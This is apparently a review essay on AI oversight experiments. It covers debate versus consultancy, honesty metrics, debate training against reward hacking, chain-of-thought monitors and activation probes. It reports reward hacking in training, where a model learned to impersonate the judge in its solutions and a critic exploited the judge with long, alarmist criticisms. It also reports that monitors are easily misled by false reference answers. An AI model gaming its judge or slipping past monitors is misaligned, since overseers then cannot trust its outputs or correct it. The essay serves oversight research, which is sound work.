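Akbir Khan, who led the 2024 experiment with persuasive debaters, objected to Roger's starting point. He argued that how convincing an argument is depends on the judge and on what else the judge hears, so a true answer that wins in a debate may have no advantage when one consultant speaks alone. For example, an AI system could produce a plausible argument that the square root of 3 is rational and another that it is irrational, and a non-expert might accept either one. The judge would find the mistake only by comparing them. When lies are more convincing, open consultancy is worse than consultancy in which a coin toss assigns the side, because a schemer free to choose can lie every time instead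 of half the time. Roger agreed that debate would probably work better for very capable systems, but thought that experiments should settle when this starts to matter.

The 2024 data from Kenton and colleagues allow a partial test. They picked out the cases in which the consultant's assigned answer matched the one it would have chosen itself. That answer was right on 88% of the reading questions, 84% of the other text questions and 71% of the questions with images. They did the same for debate, using one debater's preferred answer. Debate's lead over assigned consultancy did not carry over to this comparison. On the reading questions, judges were more accurate with open consultancy than with open debate. On the other questions, the strongest judge did about equally well with either, and weaker judges did better with consultancy.

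Debate still had one advantage, which was that judges noticed far more often when the AI system had chosen the wrong answer. In open consultancy, they tended to believe the system whether it was right or wrong. On these figures, open consultancy looks better for a developer who wants the most correct verdicts from a mostly reliable model, but a developer who mainly wants to catch the model's mistakes has a reason to prefer debate. Neither result settles Roger's bet, because these consultants weren't trained to be convincing.

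### Measuring the incentive to be honest

The gullible judge who scores 90% provides no oversight. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) use a similar example in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* to argue that judge accuracy is the wrong thing to measure. Today's models usually give the right answer, so trusting them blindly would beat most oversight methods that rely on a weak judge. The high score would come from the model's honesty, which oversight is supposed to secure.

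Their alternative is the agent score difference, which measures how much better an AI system does by telling the truth than by lying:

agent score difference = log(p_true) − log(p_false)

Here p_true is the probability the judge gives to the true answer after the system has argued for it, and p_false is the probability the judge gives to the false answer after the system has argued for that instead. If p_true is 0.8 and p_false is 0.6, the difference between their natural logs is about 0.29, so the system does slightly better by being honest. For a judge who believes everything, both probabilities are 1 and the difference is zero.

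The two probabilities come from separate conversations, so in general they don't add up to 1. They do in a debate where two copies of one model speak at the same time, because the judge reads the same transcript whichever copy is honest. If the judge gives the true answer a probability of 0.75 after such a debate, the difference is log(0.75) − log(0.25), or about 1.1. If we take the 75% in the invented example as the judge's probability, the debate scores much higher on this measure than the open consultancy, even though the consultancy was 15 points more accurate.

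Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues tried the measure on 100 grade-school mathematics problems, with GPT-4o mini as the judge. Debate gave the strongest incentive to be honest. Consultancy gave a weaker incentive than an unaided judge, whose opinion still creates an incentive because a system seeking agreement will argue for whatever the judge already thinks. Consultancy also did worse than having the judge read one argument without asking questions, so talking to the consultant seems to have made this judge easier to manipulate. The experiment was small, and it used models that lie when told to, which may not resemble a model that lies without being told to.

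The measure is useful to a developer who is choosing how to train a system and doesn't want to assume it is already honest. It is less useful to a company choosing a check for a model it already has, because it doesn't show how many wrong answers would get through.

### A critic compared with open consultancy

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal avoided the weak baseline by comparing debate with open consultancy. In the consultancy version, a strong model solves a problem and defends its solution, and a weaker judge decides whether the solution is correct. The debate version adds a critic, which uses the same strong model and says whether it agrees with the solution. Neither the solver nor the critic has to argue for something it considers false, and the judge can see the whole problem. The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 puzzles from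 ARC-AGI-2, a test of working out rules from example grids.

The experimenters scored the judges with macro-F1, which averages a judge's score on correct solutions with the score on incorrect ones. A judge who approves everything therefore scores badly even if most solutions are correct. The table gives the gains in points out of 100.

| Task | Strong model | Judge | Full debate over open consultancy | One critique over the answer alone |
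|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 | +18.5 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 | −1.6 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 | +2.3 |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 | +17.7 |
| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | +15.7 | +14.0 |

Debate clearly helped three of the five pairs. For the other two, the experiment was large enough that a gain of more than three to five points is unlikely. Where debate helped, the judge's miss rate fell by 7.3 to 10.0 points, and its false-alarm rate stayed roughly flat. Misses matter in training because a model rewarded for a wrong solution learns to produce more like it. This experiment didn't involve training, so it didn't test whether better labels lead to a better model.

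Two conditions separated the successes from the failures. The critic had to be better at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones than a judge who saw only the answer, and the judge had to check what the critic said. In reviewed samples of correct verdicts, gpt-oss-20B had worked through the problem itself 82% of the time under consultancy but only 31% of the time in a debate, where it mostly summarized the two sides' arguments. The successful judges kept checking during debates. Models being better at checking solutions than at finding them doesn't explain the difference, because this was true of all five pairs. With so few pairs, Elasky and colleagues treat the two conditions as a hypothesis. It suggests testing whether the critic outscores the judge on problems with known answers before using debate.

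In the successful pairs, the judge scored within three points of the critic, so taking the critic's verdict directly would have worked about as well without a judge. The reason to keep a judge is that a critic might lie, but these critics had no incentive to.

Debate uses more computation than consultancy, so the experimenters also tried giving consultancy more computation by adding a second consultant, who independently solved the problem and defended its own answer. In this preliminary test, limited to programming, the second consultant did not help the judge as much as a critic did. The judge's score rose by 2.1 points in the larger Qwen pair, which could be chance, and fell by 5.6 in the smaller one.

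The later speeches added nothing measurable. In the successful pairs, judges who saw only the critic's opening reached the same verdict as judges of the full debate 94% to 99% of the time. A developer could get most of the benefit from one answer, one critique and one verdict. Khan and Kenton had also found that extra rounds made no difference. In the proofs, by contrast, debate works because the rounds narrow a large dispute to a small one. The problems tested here may be too simple to need that narrowing, but so far the shorter method has matched the full debate, and future debate experiments should include it as a baseline.

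The larger Qwen pair also shows how much of a gain can depend on the baseline. The experimenters ran the judging again with a simpler prompt, and then with the 122B model as the judge. These are the macro-F1 scores out of 100:

| What the judge sees | 35B judge, original prompt | 35B judge, simpler prompt | 122B judge, original prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 66.1 | 74.6 | 80.1 |
| Open consultancy | 69.2 | 77.4 | 80.5 |
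| Answer and one critique | 84.6 | 84.7 | 84.7 |
| Full debate | 83.3 | 84.7 | 83.7 |

The scores with a critic hardly change, while the scores without one rise by up to 14 points. Debate's lead over consultancy is 14 points with the original prompt, 7.3 with the simpler one and about 3 with the larger judge. The original prompt told the judge to be suspicious of the solver's defense and to work through an example before deciding. These instructions were meant to help, but they made the small judge worse at judging alone, and simply deleting them removes about half of debate's lead.

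A developer could also use the larger judge today, since the debate already requires that model as solver and critic. When it read only the answer, it scored 80.1, about four and a half points below the small judge with one critique, which scored 84.6. A developer who suspects the larger model of dishonesty has another reason not to let it judge its own work.

### People who start with the wrong answer

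Carro and colleagues returned to human judges in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (October 2026). They collected 507 judgments across five conditions, on ten scientific and technological topics that few people know well, such as supersonic aircraft. About half the participants started with a false general belief about their topic, for example that no supersonic airliner had ever flown, so belief bias could mislead them. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the arguments.

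Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% among people who read a debate (p = 0.028) and fell from 51.3% to 48.8% among those who had a consultant. The consultant was again a weak baseline, because consultants argued for assigned answers, with each side argued in a separate run. A participant who simply moved toward the consultant's answer would have gained nothing on average.

The two groups also started ten points apart. Debate is almost 19 points ahead of consultancy in improvement, but nine points ahead in final score. The percentages imply groups of only about 92 and 80 people, so a nine-point difference could easily be chance. The debate group started below 50%, so people in it who became confused and guessed would, on average, have improved.

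A fairer comparison uses two other groups, who read a debate before discussing the question with other people or with AI models. Their accuracy started at 52.0% and 50.5%, close to the consultancy group's, and rose to 63.0% and 54.3% after the debate. Neither gain was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The results suggest that debate helps people, but probably by less than the headline figure. Discussion added little, but combining people's separate votes after the debate seemed to work better. Combined votes weighted by confidence were right 65.3% of the time, up from 45.8% before the debate.

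AI judges gave mixed results when the experimenters didn't instruct them to hold a particular belief. Debate raised GPT-5.2's score from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's score fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though that drop could be chance. It fell by a similar amount with a consultant. None of the three small open-source models improved, and Gemma-3-4B's score dropped from 72.3% to 47.5%. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information that the judge lacks. The stronger models probably knew most of the facts from their training data, which left debate little to add.

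Those high starting scores also suggest a rival method that the human experiment left out. A participant who asked GPT-5.2 for the answer and believed it would have been right about 85% of the time, compared with 57.6% after reading a debate. Leaving this method out makes sense for Carro and colleagues' purpose, because they wanted a stand-in for questions on which nobody could safely trust a model's answer. But someone who wants to know today whether supersonic airliners ever flew could ask a model or look it up, and debate is far less accurate than those alternatives.

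## Training experiments with a weak AI judge

Most of the experiments so far measured how often a judge reaches the right verdict on a fixed set of arguments. In training by reinforcement learning, by contrast, a model attempts a problem several times, the judge scores each attempt, and a small adjustment makes the model more likely to write answers like the high-scoring ones. Over many repetitions, the model can learn to produce any kind of wrong answer that the judge reliably accepts.

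A baseline that looks adequate at first can fail during training, and testing the judge beforehand may give no warning. For example, a judge might accept every answer that contains a certain phrase, which appears in one answer out of 200 when training begins. On a fixed test, this flaw would lower the judge's accuracy by at most half a percentage point. But if the share of answers containing the phrase doubled with each round of training, it would reach 64% after seven rounds. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, found that a judge's accuracy on a fixed test did not predict whether models would exploit the judge in training, even though their judges had the right answers to compare with.

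### Training a model with a critic

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, published in August 2026, Kenton and colleagues tested whether debate could prevent this kind of collapse. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition mathematics problems. The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a smaller model that stayed the same throughout. The judge solved about 67% of the held-out problems on its own. The trained model started slightly below that level and soon passed it. This setup imitates a developer using current AI to supervise the training of the next generation, which Kenton and colleagues expect to happen.

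They compared three ways of rewarding the model:

- In the RLAIF baseline, the model writes a solution and the judge decides whether the final answer is correct.
- In debate, the model also plays a critic, which reads the solution and argues against it before the judge decides.
- In the ceiling run, a program checks the final answer against the known one, and there is no judge.

The judge votes eight times on each solution. If six votes accept it, the solver's reward is 0.75 and the critic's is 0.25. Kenton and colleagues explain that after training, the developer discards the critic and uses only the model's first answer. Debate therefore adds computation during training but none when the model is used afterwards, whereas debate without training needs new speeches for every question.

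In the first two versions, known answers served only to measure the results. To track the judge, the experimenters used the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 1 when every verdict is right and around 0 when the verdicts carry no information:

MCC = (a × b − c × d) / √((a + c)(a + d)(b + c)(b + d))

In this formula, a is the number of right answers accepted, b is the number of wrong answers rejected, c is the number of wrong answers accepted and d is the number of right answers rejected. When most answers are right, a judge can perform poorly and still have high simple accuracy. If 73 of 100 answers are right, and the judge accepts all 73 and 25 of the 27 wrong ones, its accuracy is 75% but its MCC is only 0.23.

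Under the RLAIF baseline, the model's reward kept rising while the judge's MCC fell. Accuracy rose at first and then declined. The model had learned to write comments in the voice of the judge or of an imaginary critic. About 90% of its solutions contained such comments 30% of the way through training, and nearly all did by 60%. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

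In one problem, a boss puts letters 1 to 9 on top of a pile, in order, during the day, and a secretary types the top letter whenever there is time. Letter 8 has been typed by lunch, and the question is how many typing orders are possible for the afternoon. The model's answer was 128, which counts only the orders that start with letter 9. The right answer is 704, since the secretary might have typed letter 9 before lunch, or might type some older letters before it arrives. The judge accepted the model's solution, which included the remark "Bob can't find flaws", although Bob, the critic, took no part in this version.

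With a real critic, the judge's MCC stayed stable for much longer, and the model's accuracy leveled off near its peak. The model still took mathematical shortcuts, but it did not learn the habits that had fooled the judge in the baseline.

### The best moment to stop

The accuracies given earlier (72.6% for the baseline, 74.7% for debate and 77.3% for the ceiling) are the highest that each method reached on held-out problems. Debate therefore recovered 2.1 of the 4.7 points between the baseline and the ceiling, or 45%. The baseline figure combines three runs and the debate figure combines four, but the ceiling figure comes from only one. Kenton and colleagues calculate a 99.87% probability that debate's peak is really higher than the baseline's. They acknowledge that this is overconfident because it treats several attempts at the same problem as independent.

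Their practical argument for debate is mainly that it is hard to know when to stop training the baseline, and it depends little on the two points. To find the baseline's peak, they had to check its answers against known ones throughout training. A developer without known answers has only the judge's rewards to go by, and in the baseline those rose both while the model was improving and while it was getting worse. The 72.6% is therefore partly an ideal comparator, because reaching it requires knowing when to stop.

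Comparing peak accuracies understates debate's advantage, because a developer would have to know when to stop training to get the baseline's peak. Suppose the developer stopped late, when the baseline had fallen to 65% (an invented figure) but debate and the ceiling were still at their peaks. Debate would then lead by 9.7 points and recover 79% of the 12.3-point gap between the baseline and the ceiling. A method that holds its accuracy is more useful the longer a developer is likely to train past the baseline's peak.

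A developer could still detect a large decline by having experts work out the answers to 500 problems and checking the model against them from time to time. With a margin of error of about four points either way, this check would detect a fall from 72.6% to 65% but not a fall of one or two points. Anyone who read a few dozen solutions would also have noticed the model impersonating the judge. The fairest deployable alternative is probably RLAIF with precautions like these, which Kenton and colleagues didn't test. Its result would be somewhere between the peak and the late collapse. These precautions would offer less protection on tasks that experts can't check or where the exploits are harder to see.

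### The price of a stable debate

Debate needed more training steps to reach its peak. The experimenters cut the learning rate (the size of each adjustment) to a quarter to keep the two roles stable. About half of each batch trained the critic instead of the solver. Using one model for both roles may also make them interfere with each other's learning, but using two would double the memory required.

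The debate runs used a lower learning rate, which might also delay reward hacking in the baseline, so some of debate's stability could come from the learning rate. The three baseline runs differed only in their random seeds, so they don't test this. The critic probably did contribute, because learning in the debate runs seems to have leveled off about 40% of the way through training, and the impersonation still didn't appear. But RLAIF at the lower rate would be an easy baseline to add.

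The critic also exploited the judge. In preliminary runs its criticisms grew longer and it won on almost every problem, because the judge favored long arguments. Kenton and colleagues report that the solver's accuracy then collapsed. Limits of 50, 100 or 150 words prevented this, but they could also stop a critic from explaining a subtle mistake. Even with the limits, the critic used bold type and capital letters and insisted that solutions contained catastrophic errors. One prompt told it to confirm correct solutions, but late in training it rarely did, because it received no reward when the judge accepted a solution.

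All the problems had a single right answer that a program could check. Kenton and colleagues want to use debate on tasks that have no such answer, such as open-ended research, where a judge may find it much harder to tell a sound argument from a merely persuasive one. A developer would also have to tune the word limit for those tasks without being able to measure accuracy. The developer would easily notice a critic that won nearly every time, but might miss a smaller imbalance.

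In one test, the experimenters weakened the judge by removing its reasoning and limiting it to fewer than fifty words, and the baseline collapsed sooner. Adding a rebuttal from the solver brought accuracy almost back to the level of debate with the normal judge. Extra rounds had made little difference in most experiments without training, so this is some evidence that they help when the judge is very weak. In another test, a prompt told the solver to give wrong answers. Training overcame this instruction in both debate and the baseline, so the result mostly supports reinforcement learning in general. Debate's advantage was again that the judge remained more reliable.

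### Rivals tried and untried

Kenton and colleagues tried some simpler alternatives. Showing the judge two solutions and asking it to pick the better one led to faster reward hacking than the baseline. Making the solver write in short numbered steps lowered its peak accuracy. In preliminary runs, a critic that didn't learn alongside the solver did no better than RLAIF.

Kenton and colleagues name two other alternatives to debate that they didn't test. One is constrained optimization, which typically limits how far training can move a model from its original behavior. The other is updating the reward model (the model that assigns the scores) during training so it learns to reject new tricks. They think debate is more likely to keep working as models improve, because the critic improves with the solver. That is plausible, but an experiment with a fixed judge can't show it.

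Updating the reward model has had some success elsewhere. In *Cooper*, Hong, Yan and colleagues (2025) report less reward hacking and a gain of 0.54% in average accuracy for one small model. Their method gives the reward model a reference answer and uses a rule-based check to find correct examples for it to learn from. A developer would need a substitute for those reference answers to use the method on the tasks for which Kenton and colleagues want debate.

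### Two experiments with less encouraging critics

Wells and colleagues (2026) also trained debaters on mathematics with a weaker judge. According to Kenton and colleagues, the solver became more accurate, but the critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious criticisms and reward hacking got worse. Kenton and colleagues attribute part of the difference between these results and their own to the choice of problems. Wells's starting model could already solve most of them, so the experimenters had to limit its reasoning. The two sets of results are more similar than this suggests, however, because Kenton's critic also dominated until the word limits restrained it.

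A solver can improve while its judge gets worse, so a method can look good if we measure the solver's accuracy even when it looks bad by the judge's. Suppose the critic is so aggressive that the judge accepts only 30% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones. Most right answers then go unrewarded, but a right answer is still three times as likely to be rewarded as a wrong one, so training continues to push the solver toward right answers.

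In 2026, Arcadia Alignment, an AI safety research group, studied the critic's contribution without training any models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions to each problem and 50 criticisms of each solution. The group then simulated a better-trained solver by choosing the solutions that the judge scored highest, and a better-trained critic by choosing the criticisms that lowered those scores the most.

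For example, suppose solution A scores 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 after three criticisms, and solution B scores 0.6, 0.6 and 0.5. With ordinary criticisms, A has the higher average (0.63 against 0.57). With the harshest criticism of each, B scores higher (0.5 against 0.1). Switching to B is an improvement if the harshest criticism of A identified a real error, and a mistake if it was a bluff.

On 28 programming problems, visual puzzles and formal proofs, adding an ordinary critic generally made the chosen solutions more accurate, but selecting the harshest criticisms added almost nothing. A follow-up comment found that most of the benefit of generating more ordinary criticisms came from averaging the judge's scores over them. Arcadia also compared debate with a solver given extra thinking time to match the length of the debate, a baseline that most debate studies lack. Debate did better than this baseline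 on the programming problems and puzzles but worse on the proofs.

| | Kenton and colleagues | Wells and colleagues | Arcadia Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the solver improved | Training | Training | Selection from 50 drafts |
| Problems | Mathematics with room to improve | Mathematics the model had nearly mastered | 28 programming problems, puzzles and proofs |
| What happened to the critic | Exploited the judge until word limits restrained it | Learned spurious criticisms | Gained little from optimization |
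| Solver's accuracy | Held near a slightly higher peak | Rose | Generally rose with an ordinary critic |

If an ordinary critic is enough, a developer could use each batch entirely for the solver. Kenton's preliminary runs suggest that it isn't enough, and the difference between training and selection may explain the conflict. During training, a solver can learn a trick on one problem, including one that defeats an unchanging critic, and reuse it on thousands of others. Selection only chooses among existing drafts, so the solver can't learn this way. Arcadia acknowledges this limit and calls its result on optimizing the critic inconclusive.

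### Judges that solve the problem first

Other experiments support the finding that RLAIF with a fixed judge can fail. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained two small models on grade-school mathematics with judges that could not see the right answers. In 12 pairings of model and judge, average accuracy on held-out problems never rose by more than four percentage points, while the judges accepted a growing share of answers, from 57% to 91% in one pairing. Training on known answers raised the larger model's accuracy by 5.4 points but gave the smaller one no detectable gain, so the judges don't fully explain the smaller model's results.

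Kenton and colleagues say reward hacking gets worse when the judge is weaker than the model. Wang found that the severity of reward hacking was more closely related to the judge's quality than to the gap between judge and model. However, nearly all of Wang's judges were at least as large as the models they judged, so the experiment barely tests the case Kenton and colleagues describe.

In *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (July 2026), Zhou had a model judge its own answers to grade-school problems and then trained it to prefer the ones it had accepted. The acceptance rate rose from 72% to 94%, while true accuracy stayed near 20%. Accuracy was so low because the experiment suppressed the model's reasoning, which left plenty of errors to exploit. The wrong solutions looked clean, with no obvious marks such as impersonation, so a developer reading samples could easily miss the faulty arithmetic.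 Even when three judges from different model families all had to agree, they accepted 55% of the wrong answers.

A simple change to the judge's instructions worked much better. The judge's miss rate was 71.9% when Zhou told it to recalculate the solution, but 1.2% when it had to write down its own answer before using the one it was judging. Zhou also trained a model with a stricter version, in which the judge solved each problem without seeing the model's answer and accepted only a match. This judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers. The change prevented reward hacking, but the model's accuracy in mathematics stayed roughly flat.

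This is a cheap rival that a developer could use today, and Kenton and colleagues did not include it. It might have done less well in their experiment. If the judge reaches its answer independently, it accepts a wrong answer only when it makes the same mistake itself:

miss rate ≤ 1 − judge's accuracy on those problems

Zhou's judge could solve 93% of the problems, which puts the limit at 7%. Kenton's judge could solve about 67%, so the limit would be 33%, or higher if the judge did worse on the problems that the model got wrong. This judge would also reject right answers that it couldn't find itself, and the model would earn the most by reproducing the judge's answers, including the wrong ones. Zhou saw a similar limit in programming, where answering first helped the larger judges but made the smallest one worse.

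Debate is supposed to help in this situation because following a criticism should be easier than solving the problem. Kenton's rules removed some of that advantage by requiring the judge to decide whether the final answer was correct. A solution with a faulty step can still end in the right answer, so the judge sometimes had to work the answer out anyway. Neither study tested a judge that writes down its own answer and then reads the critic's argument.

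## Monitors tested with and without the right answer

The judges in the training experiments decided whether a final answer was correct. A monitor often has to decide instead whether anything went wrong on the way to the answer. Many AI models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and a second model can read it. For example, if a coding agent cheats to pass its tests, the reasoning may reveal the cheating even when the finished code looks fine.

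Some monitors return one verdict on the complete reasoning, but the one in *Beyond Content Safety* (2026) works while the first model is still writing. After each step, it decides whether there is an error, names its type, gives a confidence score, quotes the faulty words and explains the problem.

The obvious baseline is a monitor that reads only the answer shown to the user. According to *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), a study of models given misleading hints, such a monitor would miss 55.4% of the cases in which the reasoning acknowledged the hint's influence. A monitor that reads both the reasoning and the answer would still find no mention of the hint in 11.8% of the cases where a hint swayed the model.

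To score a monitor, researchers need cases whose faults they already know. Benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) are a convenient source because they come with reference answers, and some tests give those answers to the monitor too. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) uses a prompt from a benchmark called MonitorBench that gives the monitor the question, the true answer and an agent's solution. The monitor must decide whether the agent relied on a guess from the user to reach that answer. The true answer is relevant because the test counts only cases in which the agent answered correctly, but a monitor in use would rarely have it.

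### What a certified answer adds

In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) measured how much of a monitor's apparent skill comes from having the reference answer. They used 79 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of 2,500 very difficult questions. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each answered all 79 in numbered steps, producing 237 solutions. The researchers labelled 130 solutions as sound, 83 as having a wrong final answer, and 24 as reaching the right answer but containing a false step. None of the errors were planted. The 24 solutions resemble reward hacking in that the output is acceptable but the process behind it isn't.

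Eight models, ranging from Qwen3-32B to the much stronger Fable 5, then looked for the first false step in each solution. The main measure was balanced accuracy:

balanced accuracy = (share of faulty solutions flagged + share of sound solutions passed) / 2

A monitor that guesses or flags everything scores about 0.5. The table shows averages over the eight monitors, with a simple rule in the last row for comparison.

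| What the monitor sees | Balanced accuracy | First false step correctly located |
|---|---|---|
| One step at a time, no answer | 0.614 | 19.6% |
| Whole solution, no answer | 0.637 | 26.1% |
| Whole solution and an unverified answer | 0.712 | 29.1% |
| Whole solution and a certified answer | 0.796 | 37.9% |
| Certified answer, revealed after a first verdict | 0.783 | 41.8% |
| Final answers only (simple rule) | 0.888 | 0% |

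The simple rule flags a solution whenever its final answer differs from the certified one. It catches all 83 wrong answers, misses all 24 hidden errors and raises no false alarms, so its score is (83/107 + 1)/2, or 0.888. It beats the average monitor even though it ignores the reasoning. A monitor given the right answer can therefore score well without checking the argument.

Most of the monitors' gain came from the same shortcut. With a certified answer, they flagged 29.9 percentage points more of the wrong-answer solutions. On the 24 solutions where a right answer hid faulty reasoning, they flagged 8.3 points fewer, with a 95% confidence interval from 19.6 points fewer to 3.0 points more. This is no evidence that the certified answer helped on these solutions, and the sample is too small to be firm evidence that it hurt. The prompt had warned the monitors that a correct final answer does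 not guarantee sound reasoning.

Supplying the answer also hides large differences between monitors. Given a certified answer, Qwen3-32B flagged 96.2% of the wrong-answer solutions and Fable 5 flagged 98.8%. Without it, their balanced accuracies across all the solutions were 0.528 and 0.844. A developer who saw only the first comparison might reasonably choose the smaller Qwen3-32B, which would do barely better than guessing in deployment.

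The condition with no answer is the closest to what a developer could deploy, but it may still overstate how well a deployed monitor would do. A monitor that has to stop an agent before it acts can't wait for the conclusion. Yeadon and colleagues found that monitors did slightly worse when they saw one step at a time, partly because every step gave them another chance to raise a false alarm. DeepSeek V4 Flash flagged about 82% of the sound solutions when it saw them step by step.

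### Swapping the certificate

Solutions with wrong answers might contain errors that are easier to find. To rule this out, Yeadon and colleagues kept each solution the same and changed only the answer that the prompt presented as correct. They ran this test on seven of the eight monitors.

In the first swap, they took 82 solutions with wrong answers and gave monitors a certificate saying that each solution's wrong answer was correct. Flagging was 65.9 percentage points lower than with the true certificate and 38.9 points lower than with no answer. In 177 cases, a monitor had found the exact first error without help. Monitors passed the solution in only 2 of these cases when given the true answer, but in 98 when given the false one.

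The second swap used 50 sound solutions and replaced the certified answer with a wrong one that another model had given to the same question. Flagging rose by 58.0 points. Of the 199 new flags, 165 blamed a step in the middle of the sound reasoning instead of the conclusion. A monitor can evidently produce a specific, plausible-looking diagnosis because the answers don't match, so a detailed explanation is weak evidence that it checked the argument.

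Stronger monitors were no safer. Fable 5 flagged 83.3% of the wrong-answer solutions when it was given no answer, but 19.2% when the certificate supported the mistake. Gemini 3.1 Pro flagged 84.1% and 26.8%, respectively.

Yeadon and colleagues acknowledge that relying on a certificate isn't necessarily irrational. If a trustworthy source says the answer is 12 and a solution arrives at 12, that is a reason to think the solution is sound. But it is a mistake to read the resulting score as a measure of how well the monitor checks arguments. The certified answer works as an ideal comparator if the same test is also run without it, since the difference in scores shows how much the monitor depends on the answer. The certified score alone would have made these monitors look much more useful than they are.

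It is less clear how much the missed errors matter. Of the 24 hidden errors, 8 came up in exploratory reasoning or were later repaired by the model, 7 concerned side claims, and 7 were slips in calculation that didn't affect the result. Only the other two solutions lacked a valid argument for their answer. One of those problems asked whether a mute on a violin bridge raises or lowers a certain resonance frequency. The model argued that the mute lowers the amplitude, which was the wrong quantity, but the mute lowers the frequency too. A monitor that passed most of these 24 solutions wouldn't have let much harm through. But none of the errors came from a model trying to evade a monitor, so the experiment doesn't measure how often deliberate sabotage would get past one.

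### Errors in the answer key

The supposedly perfect reference answers were unreliable. Yeadon and colleagues reviewed 99 questions and judged 16 of the published answers to be wrong or physically defective. They excluded some questions and corrected the answers to 14 of the 79 they kept. Had they used the benchmark as published, they would have certified a faulty answer for about 18% of the questions they kept. One excluded question, about metal fatigue, required a maximum number of load cycles. The reference answer assumed ten million, but one million is equally standard, and a model that used it would have been marked wrong.

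Other reviews of Humanity's Last Exam found similar problems. The research organization FutureHouse concluded that about 29% of the biology and chemistry questions had incorrect or misleading answers (The Decoder, *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*). In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) confirmed only 668 of the 2,500 questions as published, revised 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. Nearly three quarters of the questions were therefore revised or left uncertain, some of them because of ambiguous wording or faulty notation rather than a wrong answer. Eight leading models scored 7 to 10 percentage points higher on the verified version, and 30 to 40 points higher on questions where the original problem or answer was wrong.

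Labels for the reasoning were noisier than labels for the answers. Physicists labeled 174 of the 237 solutions in the Yeadon experiment, and two AI models separately labeled all 237 through a form of debate. The two sets of labels agreed on whether the final answer was correct 95.6% of the time, and on whether the solution contained an error 79.3% of the time. When both sets identified a first false step, it was the same step 51.4% of the time. The lead author settled disagreements without seeing which side had proposed which label, and these decisions determined 16 of the 24 labels for hidden errors.

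If we scored the physicists against the AI labels, as we would a monitor, they would be right about whether a solution had an error only 79.3% of the time. Some of the monitors' apparent mistakes are probably due to disputable labels too. On 19 solutions where the erroneous step was the same in both sets of labels and the final standard, monitors located it 38.2% of the time without an answer and 63.2% with a certified one. Both figures are higher than on the full set, so unclear labels lower the scores, but they don't explain the gain from seeing the answer. The result of the first swap is the safest, because it depends mainly on whether the final answers were correct.

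### Small classifiers that read internal activity

All the monitors in that experiment were language models, which have to process the full text of every solution. A probe is much cheaper. It is a small classifier that reads a model's activations, the numbers that the model computes internally as it processes text. A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results:

score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b

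Here the h's are the activations, and the developer fits the weights w and the constant b to labeled examples. If the score passes a threshold, the probe raises a flag. The monitored model has already computed the activations, so the probe adds very little computation. But it requires access to the model's internals, which a customer using a commercial model over the internet usually doesn't have.

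Several teams have run probes and language-model monitors on the same cases. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) tests detection of conversations in which a model's output could lead to serious harm, such as requests for medical advice. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) tests detection of requests for help with cyberattacks. *When Do Model Internals Help?* (Guan, Chen and Pan, 2026) tests detection of harmful responses and reports AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen safe one.

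| Study | Probe | Best language-model monitor | Probe's saving in computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| McKenzie and colleagues | Catches 43% at a 1% false-alarm rate | Catches 55% at the same rate | About a million times cheaper than medium-sized monitors |
| Kramár and colleagues | 2.64% weighted error | 2.04% weighted error | More than 10,000 times cheaper |
| Guan and colleagues | AUROC of 0.971 | AUROC of 0.996 | About 760,000 times cheaper |

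The language model was more accurate in all three, but how much more depends on the measure. The most accurate probe that Guan and colleagues tested had an AUROC of 0.982, close to the language model's 0.996. But when they set each monitor's threshold to produce 5% false alarms, the probe flagged 19.0% of safe responses in the final test, and the language model flagged 5.6%. Both caught about 97% to 99% of harmful responses. In a test of monitoring responses as the model wrote them, another probe had the lower false-alarm rate (1.7% against 5.8%) but caught slightly fewer harmful responses (91.3% against 94.8%).

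The weighted error in the Google study, which counts false alarms on ordinary requests ten times as heavily as missed attacks, also hides large differences between types of attack. The chosen probe missed 42.5% of attacks disguised as part of a story, while Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 20.7%. On well-known jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards), the probe missed 2.4% and Flash missed 8.7%. The overall margins of error are wide, so the ranking could easily change with different data.

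Most of these comparisons come from people developing probes, and the probes often had advantages. Kramár and colleagues trained each probe design 100 times, kept the best version and set its threshold to minimize the weighted error. Their language models answered only yes or no, so they had no threshold to adjust. The team tried eight other prompts for them, with little benefit. McKenzie and colleagues found that a probe could beat the best prompted language model after training on examples from the test settings, but they acknowledge that they didn't train the language models on those examples. In *Beyond Linear Probes* (2025), a probe with 5,377 parameters (adjustable numbers) outperformed GPT-4o mini, Claude 3 Haiku and o3-mini in preliminary tests, but none of those three models was trained specifically as a safety monitor.

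### Probes on written reasoning

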